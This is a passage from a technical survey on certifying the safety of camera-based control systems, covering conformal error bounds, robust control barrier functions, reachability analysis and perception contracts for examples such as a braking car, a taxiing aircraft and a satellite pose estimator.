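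Waite and colleagues calculated regional bounds for Mountain Car from runs of the final controller, as exchangeability requires. They recorded 4,000 simulated runs and used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to calibrate the bounds and 2,000 for testing. Separating the first two groups matters because regions fitted to the calibration runs could make the bounds look better than they are.

A search program compares many ways of dividing the states into boxes and favors those with small error bounds in the regions the car visits most. The best-performing version also gives more weight to early time steps, because an early error widens all the later reachable sets.

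For each region, the program records each run's largest error there and applies the rank formula to these values. Each of the seven regions gets a seventh of the permitted 5% failure probability, so its bound is the 1,491st smallest of the 1,500 values.

The reachability tool, Verisig, receives the car's dynamics, the controller and, for each region $i$, a bound $\varepsilon_i$ on how far the estimated position may be from the true position. When a reachable set overlaps several regions, Verisig saves time by dropping any case it can show is already covered by another.

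Waite and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that uses a different bound for each time step instead of each region.

| Bounds | Widest reachable set | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One per time step | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| Two regions | 0.456 | 2,405 s |
| Three regions | 0.203 | 2,084 s |
| Four regions | 0.168 | 2,261 s |
| Seven regions | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

Using seven regions roughly halves the width of the widest set, but using two gives worse results than the time-based bounds. Four regions give about half the improvement of seven in less than half the time.

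The 95% confidence may not hold for these sets, because the calibration runs started anywhere between −0.55 and −0.45 on the track, whereas the sets in the table start between −0.51 and −0.49. Only a fifth of the calibration runs started in this narrower interval. If all the failures occurred in those runs, the bounds would fail in 25% of them.

The experiment also shows that the network's training data need not resemble the conditions of use. The network trained on images with altered contrast, and the calibration runs added blur. The blur increased errors in some regions, but the bounds allow for this because the calibration runs included it.

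### Keypoints and object poses

So far each bound has limited the error in a single number. The pose of an object, its position and orientation, consists of six. Yang and Pavone start with a network that locates keypoints on a known object. For keypoint $k$, let $y_k$ be the true location in the image, $\hat y_k$ the network's most likely location and $w_k$ the probability that the network assigns to it. They give each calibration image the score

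$$\max_k\; w_k\,\|y_k - \hat y_k\|,$$

which is large when the network is confident and wrong about at least one keypoint. The rank formula turns these scores into a threshold $\tau$.

In a new image, each true keypoint should lie within a circle of radius $\tau / w_k$ around the location the network predicts. With $\tau = 0.6$, a keypoint with probability $w_k = 0.3$ gets a radius of 2 pixels, and one with probability 0.05 gets 12 pixels. Because the score uses the worst keypoint in each image, all the circles contain their true keypoints with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

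The geometry of the camera then determines the set of poses that place every keypoint inside its circle. This set contains the true pose with the same probability. If the set is empty, that is a warning not to trust the estimate. Otherwise, an optimisation program computes how far the true pose could be from a single estimated pose. This takes about eight seconds, which is too long for a moving vehicle.

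Yang and Pavone tested the method on photographs of eight household objects that partly hide one another. They calibrated it on 200 images and tested it on 1,214, which included those 200. With a permitted failure rate of 10%, the sets contained the true pose in about 90% of the test images, though the overlap probably makes the coverage look slightly better than it would be on new images. Many of the error bounds were reasonably tight, but others allowed a rotation error of 180 degrees, which doesn't rule out any orientation.

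Later work has tried to make the bounds tighter. A single camera usually measures distance less accurately than sideways position, so a spherical bound is wider than necessary in most directions. *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation* (Shaikewitz, Georgiou and Carlone, 2025) computes an ellipsoid instead. If the position is uncertain by 1 m along the line of sight and 0.1 m across it, the ellipsoid has a hundredth of the sphere's volume. The paper reports much smaller position bounds than earlier methods and similar orientation bounds.

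Shaikewitz and colleagues calibrate each keypoint separately, which weakens the guarantee for the pose. If each of ten keypoints is inside its region with 90% probability, the probability that all ten are inside is 35% if the errors are independent and zero in the worst case. They expect the probability to be higher in practice because errors at different keypoints tend to occur together. They present this objection as a correction to the earlier work, but it does not apply to a score that uses the worst keypoint.

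### When the conditions change

A spacecraft approaching a damaged satellite must estimate the satellite's pose from camera images. Engineers have no labelled photographs from orbit, so they calibrate with computer-generated ones. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) measures how much this reduces coverage. It applies Yang and Pavone's method to real photographs of a satellite model, taken in a laboratory under soft light or a harsh lamp.

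With a permitted failure rate of 10%, the sets should contain the true pose in at least 90% of the images. They contained it in 80.4% under soft light and 66.0% under the lamp. Many of the failures were silent, meaning that the set contained some poses but not the true one. Silent failures occurred in 8.0% of the images under soft light and 18.1% under the lamp.

If engineers know a limit on the change in conditions, they can widen the bound in advance. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If this distance between the calibration scores and the later scores is at most $\delta$, then

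$$\Pr(\rho_{\text{new}} \le \hat\varepsilon) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-\delta.$$

An engineer can therefore keep the failure rate below $\alpha$ by calibrating at $\alpha - \delta$. Suppose 5% of the calibration images show fog, and the share may rise to 7% in use. The distance $\delta$ is then at most 2%. For a failure rate of 5%, the engineer calibrates at 3% and takes the 970th smallest of 999 errors instead of the 950th. If fog could rise to 20%, $\delta$ could be as large as 15%, and this method could not give a finite bound with a 5% failure rate.

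The satellite results show how pessimistic this allowance can be. With a permitted failure rate of 30%, coverage under the lamp was only 1.5% instead of 70%, so the total variation distance is at least about 68%. The bound cannot be widened by that much. Yet with a permitted failure rate of 5%, the same calibration images gave 96.8% coverage. The limit allows for the worst possible difference between the distributions, but the actual loss of coverage depends on how many later errors exceed the chosen threshold. Without labelled real images, an engineer could not have known which failure rate would work.

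The correction can be less pessimistic if the engineer knows in more detail how conditions have changed. For example, if the share of fog rises from 5% to 20%, the engineer can weight each calibration error from fog by 4 and each one from clear conditions by about 0.84 before choosing the bound. The engineer must know the new share of fog, and the errors within fog must stay the same. This method does not help with conditions missing from the calibration data, such as snow.

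Slope bounds can also account for a limited change in conditions. If the error changes by at most 0.01 m per degree of sun altitude, and the sun may be up to 10 degrees higher or lower than in the training images, the engineer adds 0.1 m to the bound. She also has to estimate the limit per degree from dense samples.

For the satellite, Chenni and colleagues changed the calibration images instead of the failure rate. They trained a network to make computer-generated images look like the real photographs while keeping the satellite's shape and position, so the original labels remained valid. The training needed no labels for the real photographs. They tried two networks, which performed almost equally well, and the table shows the results with one of them.

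| Light | Calibration images | Coverage at 10% permitted failures | Silent failures | Coverage at 30% permitted failures | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | Computer-generated | 80.4% | 8.0% | 10.4% | 43.5% |
| Soft | Altered | 93.6% | 2.9% | 92.1% | 1.3% |
| Lamp | Computer-generated | 66.0% | 18.1% | 1.5% | 26.0% |
| Lamp | Altered | 92.9% | 2.9% | 87.9% | 3.1% |

The altered images restored the coverage but made the circles much larger. In two example photographs, the median radius at a permitted failure rate of 10% rose from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. At a permitted failure rate of 5%, coverage remained slightly below 95%, at 94.5% and 93.7%.

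This correction has no formal guarantee, because the remaining difference between altered and real images is unknown. The keypoint network has to make similar errors on both, even if they do not look exactly alike. The test also favoured the method, because the network that altered the images had trained on the same laboratory photographs used as the test set. Chenni and colleagues acknowledge that a mission may have few representative photographs beforehand, and that coverage may drop again under conditions those photographs do not include.

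## Controllers that stay safe under a bounded perception error

Once engineers have a bound on the perception error, from a camera model or labelled data, they can design the controller to keep a matching margin. For a car approaching a stopped obstacle, calculating that margin takes only a few lines.

At 15 m/s, with brakes that slow the car by 5 m/s², stopping takes $15^2/(2 \times 5) = 22.5$ m. At 20 frames per second, the car travels another 0.75 m between frames. With a perfect observer, the controller would therefore have to brake at a distance of 23.25 m. If the estimate $\hat d$ can be wrong by up to $E$, it has to brake as soon as

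$$\hat d \le 23.25 + E.$$

In the last frame before braking, the estimate is still above this threshold, so the true distance is more than 23.25 m. One frame later it is more than 22.5 m, which is enough. (This assumes that the controller knows the speed exactly and that the brakes act at once and stay on.)

With $E = 2$ m the threshold is 25.25 m, and with $E = 10$ m it is 33.25 m. Suppose the network reports an obstacle only if it estimates the distance at 30 m or less. With $E = 10$ m, the network could fail to report an obstacle 21 m away, so the car cannot safely drive at 15 m/s. Its highest safe speed is about 13.9 m/s.

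A camera with a longer range would allow 15 m/s, but the car would sometimes brake much too early. If the network underestimates by the full 10 m, the car starts braking 43.25 m from the obstacle and stops more than 20 m short of it. A state-dependent bound reduces this early braking. If the error is at most 10% of the true distance, the threshold is only 25.6 m, even though the error at 100 m can be as large as 10 m.

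### Barrier functions

Few systems are simple enough for a single braking threshold. A control barrier function generalises the idea by giving every state $s$ a safety margin $B(s)$, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The margin's rate of change has a part $B_0(s)$ that does not depend on the command $u$ and a part $B_1(s)\,u$ that is proportional to it. The controller has to choose $u$ so that

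$$B_0(s) + B_1(s)\,u \ge -\alpha(B(s)),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The margin may shrink quickly when it is large but not at all when it reaches zero, so the safe set is an invariant set. At each moment, an optimisation program finds the command closest to the one the designer would prefer that satisfies the condition.

For the braking car, let the margin $B = d - v^2/10$ be the distance left over after full braking, and let $\alpha(B) = B$. If $u$ is the deceleration, the margin changes at a rate of $-v + vu/5$. At 15 m/s and 30 m from the obstacle, the margin is 7.5 m and the condition requires a deceleration of at least 2.5 m/s². At the same speed and 22.5 m from the obstacle, it requires the full 5 m/s².

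The controller cannot evaluate this condition exactly if it has only an estimate $\hat s$. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, therefore add terms for the error:

$$B_0(\hat s) + B_1(\hat s)\,u - \varepsilon\,\big(L_0 + L_\alpha + L_1\|u\|\big) \ge -\alpha(B(\hat s)).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ bounds the error, and $L_0$, $L_\alpha$ and $L_1$ bound how fast $B_0$, $\alpha(B)$ and $B_1$ can change with the state. The last error term grows with the command because an error in the command's predicted effect can do more harm when the command is strong. If the condition holds at the estimate, the ordinary condition holds at every state within $\varepsilon$ of it, including the true one.

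In the braking example, an error in the distance affects only $\alpha(B)$, so $L_\alpha = 1$ and the other two constants are zero. With an estimated distance of 30 m and an error of up to 2 m, the car has to brake at 3.17 m/s² or more. The ordinary condition requires the same deceleration at a true distance of 28 m.

Dean and colleagues assume that the image depends only on the state and that no two states produce the same image. The first assumption means the light and weather can't vary, and the second excludes cases like the foggy image that fits two distances. They also estimate the three constants by sampling on a grid, so the true values could be higher. In their theory the command can change continuously, but a camera delivers separate frames.

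They tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to keep its tilt within limits. In one test, they shifted the measured tilt angle by a constant 0.2. The ordinary controller left the safe set, but the robust one stayed inside. In another test, a kernel regression estimated the tilt and position from the images of a fixed virtual camera. Kernel regression is a simpler method than a neural network, and this one was trained on 800 images. Again, only the robust controller stayed safe. The regression's largest error was 0.201, slightly above the 0.2 the controller was designed for, so the guarantee did not strictly cover that run.

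### When the margin is too cautious

Sometimes no available command satisfies the robust condition. Suppose the braking car is 22.5 m from the obstacle and the network underestimates the distance by 2 m. The estimated margin is then −2 m, and the condition subtracts another 2 m for a possible overestimate. The condition therefore requires a deceleration of 6.33 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver, although full braking would stop the car in time. Designers often allow the program to violate the condition at a penalty, so that it always returns a command. The proof then no longer guarantees safety in the original safe set.

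Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, avoid some of these failures with a different extra term:

$$B_0(\hat s) + B_1(\hat s)\,u + \alpha(B(\hat s)) \ge \gamma_1\|B_1(\hat s)\| + \gamma_2\|B_1(\hat s)\|^2.$$

An error in the estimate affects the system only by changing the command, and $B_1$ measures how strongly the command affects the margin. If the error in the command is at most $\gamma_1$, the system stays in the original safe set. If it is larger, the system may leave that set, but only by a limited amount that depends on $\gamma_2$. For example, with $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = 1$, $\alpha(B) = B$ and a command error of up to 2, the margin can fall as low as −0.25.

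Designers can build this controller without an error bound, but they need one to work out which guarantee applies. If commands can be arbitrarily strong, the new condition can be met whenever the ordinary one can. A car's brakes have limited force, so a car may be unable to meet the new condition even when it can meet the ordinary one.

The new condition can also be too cautious. Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a robot that had to stay in a corridor while following a path that swung outside it. They chose errors that made the robot appear farther from danger than it was. With the ordinary controller, the robot left the safe set at an error of only 0.1. With $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = 2$, it was safe at that error, but it stayed near the middle of the corridor and hardly followed the path. Very high values of $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ can reduce the tolerable error, because they make the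 controller overreact to small changes in the estimate.

In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) adjust such parameters while the vehicle is moving and demonstrate the method on a tracked vehicle driving among obstacles. More recent papers on these conditions include *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) and *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (2026).

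### Passing a network's error bound to the controller check

Barrier functions help engineers design a controller. If the controller already exists, engineers can instead compute which states the system could reach when the estimates are wrong. In *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (2021), Wang, Huang and colleagues propose a two-step method for this. A verifier bounds the network's output for all images near the current one, and a second program uses that bound to compute reachable sets.

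A system with a single state variable shows how the error enters. Let $s_{t+1} = s_t + u_t$ and $u_t = -k\hat s_t$, with an estimation error of at most $E$. If the reachable set at step $t$ extends a distance $W_t$ to either side of zero, then

$$W_{t+1} = |1-k|\,W_t + k\,E.$$

With perfect estimates, the controllers with $k = 0.5$ and $k = 1.5$ both halve the deviation at every step, although the stronger one overshoots to the other side. Under the same bounded perception error, the width settles at $E$ for $k = 0.5$ and at $3E$ for $k = 1.5$, so the stronger controller needs three times the safety margin.

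Wang and colleagues found a similar difference between four controllers for an electric motor. The motor's speed and current each had to stay between −0.5 and 0.5, and the estimates could be off by 0.05. All four controllers are stable, but the program could verify only three of them for the next 15 steps.

Wang and colleagues also varied the error bound for one of the three, the motor. They report that it is provably safe for errors up to 0.05 but not for errors of 0.1 or more. This limit reveals little about the controller, because the run starts from an estimate of 0.45 for both quantities. With an error of 0.1, the true starting values could be 0.55, which is outside the safe range.

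Wang and colleagues demonstrate the two steps on separate examples. For the first step, a small network classifies handwritten digits as odd or even, and its output stands in for a state estimate. They assume that the network makes no error on an undisturbed image, so the error bound would have to be widened to include its errors on such images.

### Reachability with the worst error at every moment

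For systems that are not linear, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, work backwards from failure. Let $\ell(s)$ be the distance from state $s$ to the nearest unsafe state, negative if $s$ is itself unsafe. The method computes $D_t(s)$, the smallest value of $\ell$ that the worst possible errors could cause between time $t$ and the end of the run. In discrete steps, the calculation is

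$$D_t(s) = \min\Big(\ell(s),\ \min_{|\eta| \le E} D_{t+1}\big(f(s,\,g(h^*(s) + \eta))\big)\Big).$$

It starts at the final time, where $D = \ell$, and goes back one step at a time. If $D$ is positive in the starting state, no sequence of errors within the bound can cause a failure. Lin and colleagues solve the continuous-time version, a differential equation, on a grid of states.

With a simple controller, a program can find the worst error $\eta$ exactly. With a neural controller, Lin and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to bound the commands for all estimates within the error bound, and then assume the most harmful command in that range. This is still sound but more cautious. Their method was less cautious than NNV in a test with a simulated rover and one obstacle. For the same controller and error bound, the set of states NNV could not rule out as unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as theirs,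 and the ratio grew with run length.

The error bounds for the taxiing aircraft come from the network's errors on simulated test images, and each bound covers a different share of those errors. An aircraft that starts on the centreline provably stays on the runway for 20 seconds if its perception errors stay within the bound that covers 99.68% of the observed errors. The proof fails for the bound that covers 99.7%, but it succeeds with that bound for some controllers with different gains.

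The 99.68% applies to single images, not whole runs. If later errors are independent and stay within the bound at the same rate, a 20-second run with 20 estimates per second has only about a 28% chance of staying within the bound throughout.

The calculation is also pessimistic because it lets the error jump from the largest overestimate to the largest underestimate at any moment and uses the same error bound for the whole runway.

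Random testing, by contrast, can miss unsafe states. Lin and colleagues simulated a lunar rover that drives in the dark and whose position estimate can drift by up to 0.1 m per second in each direction. They ran 10,000 simulations with random errors from each state on a grid. The results hardly changed after the first thousand, but the simulations still missed many unsafe states that the backward calculation identified. Random errors tend to cancel out, so the simulations rarely produce the long series of errors in one direction that a collision may require.

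The rover can remove its position error by switching on its headlights, but this uses a lot of energy. Lin and colleagues used the reachable sets to calculate how long it can safely drive in the dark from each state. In their simulations, the rover avoided collisions while using the lights only when necessary.

Like Tiler's tiles, the grid restricts the method to systems with few variables.

### Observers with memory

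So far, each estimate has depended on a single image. An observer with memory predicts the next state from the last estimate and the command, and then uses the new measurement to correct the prediction. The Luenberger observer, a standard design in control engineering, has the form

$$\hat s_{t+1} = f(\hat s_t, u_t) + K\,\big(y_t - c(\hat s_t)\big),$$

where $y_t$ is the sensor's reading and $c(\hat s_t)$ is the reading that the sensor would give if the estimate were correct. The gain $K$ determines how strongly the observer reacts to the difference.

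Suppose the braking car drives at a constant, known speed and uses the network's distance estimate for each frame as the reading. With $K = 0.1$, the error $\Delta_t$ of the corrected estimate follows

$$\Delta_{t+1} = 0.9\,\Delta_t + 0.1\,n_t,$$

where $n_t$ is the network's error in frame $t$. A 10-metre error in a single frame shifts the estimate by only 1 m. After ten such frames in a row the shift is 6.5 m, and if the error persists it approaches 10 m.

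If engineers know only that no frame is off by more than 10 m, memory does not improve the bound. Memory helps if they also know that large errors are brief. Suppose errors stay below 2 m except for single frames that are off by up to 10 m, at most once every 20 frames. Once any initial error has faded, the corrected estimate is off by at most 2.9 m, and the braking threshold falls from 33.25 m to about 26.2 m. But an initial error of 10 m takes 22 frames to fall below 1 m, and the car travels 16.5 m in that time.

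A neural network can replace the fixed gain. *Neural Observer with Lyapunov Stability Guarantee for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2022) gives conditions, in the form of matrix inequalities, under which such an observer is stable for linear systems. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, train a neural observer and a neural controller together and prove that the combined system is stable. Their observer is

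$$\hat s_{t+1} = f(\hat s_t, u_t) + \phi\big(\hat s_t,\ y_t - c(\hat s_t)\big) - \phi(\hat s_t, 0).$$

The network $\phi$ computes the correction. Subtracting $\phi(\hat s_t, 0)$ keeps a correct estimate correct. The controller receives the reading as well as the estimate, so it can respond differently to two states with the same estimate.

The proof uses a Lyapunov function $V$, which works like a measure of energy. It is zero when the system has reached its goal and the estimate is correct, and positive otherwise. If it shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at every step,

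$$V(s_{t+1}, \Delta_{t+1}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(s_t, \Delta_t),$$

the system approaches the goal and the estimation error approaches zero. During training, a fast search looks for states that violate this condition, and the networks learn from them. Afterwards α,β-CROWN checks the condition for all states in a region where $V$ is below a certain value.

Yang and colleagues require $V$ to shrink only inside the region they certify, and they check that the system cannot leave that region. Earlier methods required $V$ to shrink throughout a fixed box of states, which may include states from which the system cannot recover. Under that requirement, the search kept finding violations for a simulated drone, and training never produced a verifiable system.

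They verified two simulated systems. One is a pendulum that has to balance upright with a weak motor and a sensor that measures only its angle. The other is a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has to hold its height using six lidar beams. Verification took 94 seconds for the pendulum and 8.9 hours for the drone. A follow-up, *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024), also treats the true state and the estimation error as joint inputs.

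Yang and colleagues assume a sensor with a known formula and no noise, so the only uncertainty is in the starting state. They leave images to future work. A camera network does not meet their assumptions because its error may not fade with time, and the observer would need a formula for the image expected in each state. A designer can avoid needing this formula by treating the network's estimates as noisy readings and choosing an observer whose error stays bounded when the noise is bounded. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite earlier work that combines such observers with barrier functions.

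### Finding the errors that cause failures

When a proof fails, engineers can use the network's actual errors to search for failures. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) do this for the taxiing aircraft in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*. They place the aircraft at about a million combinations of position and heading in the flight simulator, give the network the image from each one, and record the resulting command. From these commands, they calculate backwards to find which starting states lead off the runway.

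Repeating the calculation with a perfect observer shows that some states are unsafe even without perception error, because the aircraft is too close to the edge and pointing away from the centreline. The additional unsafe states with the network are due to perception.

Many of the unsafe states are near the edges of the runway. When the aircraft is near an edge and points away from the centreline, the camera sees little of the runway and the network's errors are unusually large. The right side has more unsafe states than the left because the camera is on the right wing and has a poorer view of the runway when the aircraft is on that side.

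One group of failures came from a painted marking at the side of the runway, which the network mistook for the centreline. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking in the images, the aircraft taxied safely from the same starting state. It also taxied safely from that state at night, when the marking was too dark to see. Farther along the runway, darkness caused other failures because the centreline was not clearly visible.

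The search took about 6.5 hours. Simulating a complete run from every grid state would have taken an estimated 67.5 days, because the simulator would have to produce new images at every step. Random testing needed an average of 145 runs to find one failure caused by the marking.

Chakraborty and Bansal also tested a wheeled robot that navigates offices by camera. The network steered the robot into gaps that were too narrow and failed to detect a glass door. It also steered the robot into one wall, but no longer did so after the researchers changed the wall's colour.

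These searches can miss failures because the network may make a large error between neighbouring grid states, which on the runway are 0.22 m apart sideways, 1.5 m apart lengthways and 0.56 degrees apart in heading. Each calculation also covers only one time of day. But engineers can use the images from the unsafe states to decide which situations need more training data.

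## Perception contracts derived from the safety requirement

Designers can also start from the safety requirement and calculate which perception errors the system can tolerate. Take the braking car from the previous section, which drives at 15 m/s and brakes fully once the estimated distance is 25.25 m or less. At a true distance of 40 m, every estimate is safe, even one of 300 m, because the car can still stop if it starts braking one frame later. When the true distance is between 22.5 and 23.25 m, the car has to brake in the current frame, so the estimate must not exceed 25.25 m, but it can be too low by any amount.

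An error of 10 m at long range is therefore harmless, but an overestimate of 3 m at 23 m causes a collision. A uniform error bound would have to be 2 m at every distance to guarantee safety here, which would reject many safe networks.

### Conformance and correctness

A perception contract records such limits as a set $M(s)$ of allowed estimates for each true state $s$. Let $R$ be a set of safe states. In the definition that Miao and colleagues use, a contract has to meet two conditions:

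- **Conformance:** $h(s,e) \in M(s)$ for every $s$ in $R$ and every permitted $e$.
- **Correctness:** $f(s, g(y)) \in R$ for every $s$ in $R$ and every estimate $y$ in $M(s)$.

Conformance and correctness together imply safety. Suppose the system is in $R$ at step $t$. Conformance guarantees that the estimate $h(s_t, e_t)$ lies in $M(s_t)$, and correctness then guarantees that the next state is in $R$. A system that starts in $R$ therefore never leaves it, even if the conditions $e_t$ change during the run.

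Each condition is easy to meet without the other. If $M(s)$ contains every possible estimate, all networks conform, but the system is probably unsafe under the worst of those estimates. If $M(s)$ contains only the true value $h^*(s)$, correctness holds for any controller that keeps the system in $R$ with a perfect observer, but no real network conforms. For a given controller and a given $R$, the largest correct contract is

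$$M_{\max}(s) = \{\,y : f(s, g(y)) \in R\,\}.$$

The limits for the braking car are an example. Calculating this set requires no images and no knowledge of the network.

Some requirements change over time. For instance, an aircraft has to stay inside a narrowing corridor as it approaches the runway. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses reachable sets instead of an invariant set. These sets contain every state the system could reach if perception returned any estimate in $M$, and correctness means that all these states meet the requirement. The network has to conform only in these states, since the step-by-step argument above then keeps the real system among them. The argument is not circular, because the sets are computed from $M$ rather than from the network.

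### Fitting a contract to a lane-keeping network

The set $M_{\max}$ can have a complicated shape, and engineers may want a contract they can read. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, divide the states into cells and use a piecewise-affine contract, which has a separate linear formula for each cell:

$$M(s) = \{\,y : \|y - (A_i\,h^*(s) + b_i)\| \le r_i\,\} \quad \text{for } s \text{ in cell } i.$$

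Linear regression on labelled images gives $A_i$ and $b_i$, so the centre of the set follows the network's usual estimate, including any systematic bias. The safety requirement determines the radius $r_i$. An optimisation program searches the cell for the unsafe estimate closest to the centre, and $r_i$ is set just below the distance between them. The contract is then correct by construction, and only the network's conformance to it remains to be tested.

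Suppose the state is a single number, $s_{t+1} = s_t - 0.5\,y_t$, and $R$ is the interval from −1 to 1. The safe estimates in state $s$ run from $2s - 2$ to $2s + 2$. If the network returns $0.9s$ on average, the closest unsafe estimate in the cell from 0 to 1 occurs at $s = 1$, where the centre is 0.9 and anything below 0 is unsafe. The radius for that cell is therefore about 0.9. A smaller cell from 0 to 0.2 has a radius of about 1.78, so using smaller cells allows the contract to include more of the network's outputs. Because the contract is symmetric around the centre, it still excludes some safe estimates. At $s = 1$, estimates up to 4 are safe, but the contract for the larger cell stops at 1.8.

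Hsieh and colleagues applied the method to a simulated electric car with LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings. The system uses these markings to calculate the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. The images showed roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn. The car had to stay within 2 metres of the lane centre, and the contract covered positions up to 1.2 metres from the centre and angles up to 15 degrees. After computing the contract, they used CBMC, a program that checks C code, to confirm that the controller code was safe with every estimate the contract allows.

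With the finest division, into 160 cells, more than 90% of the network's outputs conformed in several cells, but hardly any did in a band of others. This is because Hsieh and colleagues proved safety by requiring that the car's tracking error, a combination of distance and angle, never grows. In the one-number example, the corresponding requirement is $|s_{t+1}| \le |s_t|$. For positive $s$, it allows estimates from 0 to $4s$, a range that shrinks to a single point as $s$ approaches zero, where the original requirement still allows estimates from −2 to 2.

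Hsieh and colleagues argue that the failure matters little when the tracking error is near zero, because the car is then centred and pointing straight ahead. This is reasonable for that one state, but their tracking error is also zero when the car is off-centre and heading back at a certain angle, so the band includes such states too. With a different measure of tracking error, the failures shrank to a small area around the centre. They found the same pattern for a robot that drives between rows of maize and tobacco and may drift at most 23 cm to either side.

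A contract can also be a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the state, such as whether the car is more than half a metre left of the centre, and gives a set of allowed estimates at the end of each branch. Unlike a uniform grid, a tree can use fine divisions where the network's errors change quickly and coarse ones elsewhere. Mitra and colleagues also mention logical formulas and small neural networks as possible forms. They describe methods that search the correct contracts for the one with the highest conformance on the collected data.

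### Removing lighting conditions until the proof succeeds

Sometimes no contract is both correct and close to the network's real behaviour, because the network is too inaccurate in some conditions. Li and colleagues therefore use an algorithm to narrow the operating domain. Their main example is a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. A network finds known points on the runway, and a geometric program calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun vary.

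The algorithm starts with the full range of both conditions and repeats the following steps:

1. It fits a contract to simulated images. Regression gives the centre of the allowed set for each state, and quantile regression gives a radius that covers a chosen share of the outputs.
2. It computes the aircraft's reachable sets under this contract.
3. If all the sets meet the requirement, it stops and returns the contract with the remaining conditions.
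4. If some set lies completely outside the requirement, it stops and reports a counterexample.
5. If a set lies partly outside, it splits the starting states into smaller groups and removes lighting conditions in which the estimates are far from the truth. It always keeps one nominal condition in which the system is known to work.

For aircraft that started between 118 and 122 metres above the ground, the algorithm found a contract after 12 rounds. The lighting conditions it kept do not form a simple range. The algorithm removed many conditions with very dim or very bright ambient light, but also some with nearly normal ambient light, because glare from the sun hid the runway points. At the same sun angles it kept some dimmer conditions, because the sun made up for the weak ambient light. Testing brightness and sun angle separately could have missed this interaction.

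With starting heights from 100 to 140 metres, the algorithm reported a counterexample instead. The aircraft violated the requirement in all 30 simulations run from the reported states and conditions.

The second example is a racing drone that flies through a series of gates in fog or dim light. The simulator renders realistic views of a laboratory, and a particle filter estimates the drone's position from them by tracking many possible positions at once. The algorithm needed 23 rounds, and the conditions it kept are close to clear air and bright light.

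| | Landing | Drone racing |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance on the images used for fitting | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance in new simulated runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe runs in the remaining conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Safe runs in the removed conditions | 2 of 10 | 1 of 20 |

The last two rows suggest that the algorithm separated good conditions from bad ones well. But the safety proof assumes that every estimate falls within the contract, and about 410 of the roughly 30,000 estimates from the 30 new landings did not, an average of 14 per landing. In one landing, the aircraft left the computed reachable sets, though it still met the requirement. All 30 landings were safe, but a sample of that size shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

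Li and colleagues choose the number of samples with the same kind of formula used earlier for calibration samples. The formula requires about 34,500 samples to show with 99.9% confidence that the true conformance is at most one percentage point below the measured value, and they used 40,000. Strictly, the formula applies only to a contract chosen before sampling, but the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples. A separate test set would avoid this problem. The drone adds another difficulty because its particle filter retains information from earlier images, so its estimate depends on the path as well as the current state. Li and colleagues therefore sample along the planned path, which makes the measured conformance specific to that path.

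Some of the same researchers have also used contracts to design a controller that lands a drone on a pad and to verify drones flying in formation.

### The weakest assumption about perception

A fitted contract depends on a particular network. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, derive a perception requirement for the taxiing aircraft without using any network. They model the controller and the aircraft's motion as a finite-state system and first check that it is safe with a perfect observer. Any failure at this point comes from the controller. They then let perception return any estimate in any true state and compute which sequences of estimates keep the aircraft safe.

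In a simple example, a taxiway has three positions, "left", "centre" and "right". The controller moves the aircraft one position to the right if the estimate is "left", one position to the left if it is "right", and straight ahead if it is "centre". The aircraft leaves the taxiway only if the estimate is "left" at the right-hand edge or "right" at the left-hand edge. In the centre, every estimate is safe because the aircraft can get no farther than an edge. The network therefore only has to avoid confusing one edge with the other, and the aircraft would still be safe if the network mistook the centre for an edge half the time.

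The algorithm for larger systems works backwards from failure. It marks each state from which the system could fail before perception can influence it again, then forbids every estimate that leads to a marked state. It forbids nothing else, so the result is the weakest assumption that guarantees safety, and a perception component keeps the system safe if and only if all its sequences of estimates satisfy that assumption. Developers can extract rules about individual states from it, such as the one about the two edges, and use them as requirements when training and testing a network.

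Păsăreanu and colleagues also compute an assumption that uses only the estimates, because a monitor in the aircraft cannot observe the true position. This assumption has to be stricter. If the three-position aircraft could start anywhere, the first estimate must not be "left", even if the aircraft is on the left, because the same estimate would be unsafe if it were on the right. The first estimate must not be "right" either. The only allowed sequence is "centre" repeated forever, under which the aircraft never corrects its position. The assumption is more useful if the aircraft is known to start in the centre. After one "left", there must then be a "right" before the next "left".

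PACTI, a tool that Mitra and colleagues describe, performs a similar calculation. It removes from the system requirement the part that the controller already guarantees, and the remainder is the contract for perception. Users can also set a minimum probability of meeting the system requirement, and the contract then allows occasional errors.

### Combining scenarios

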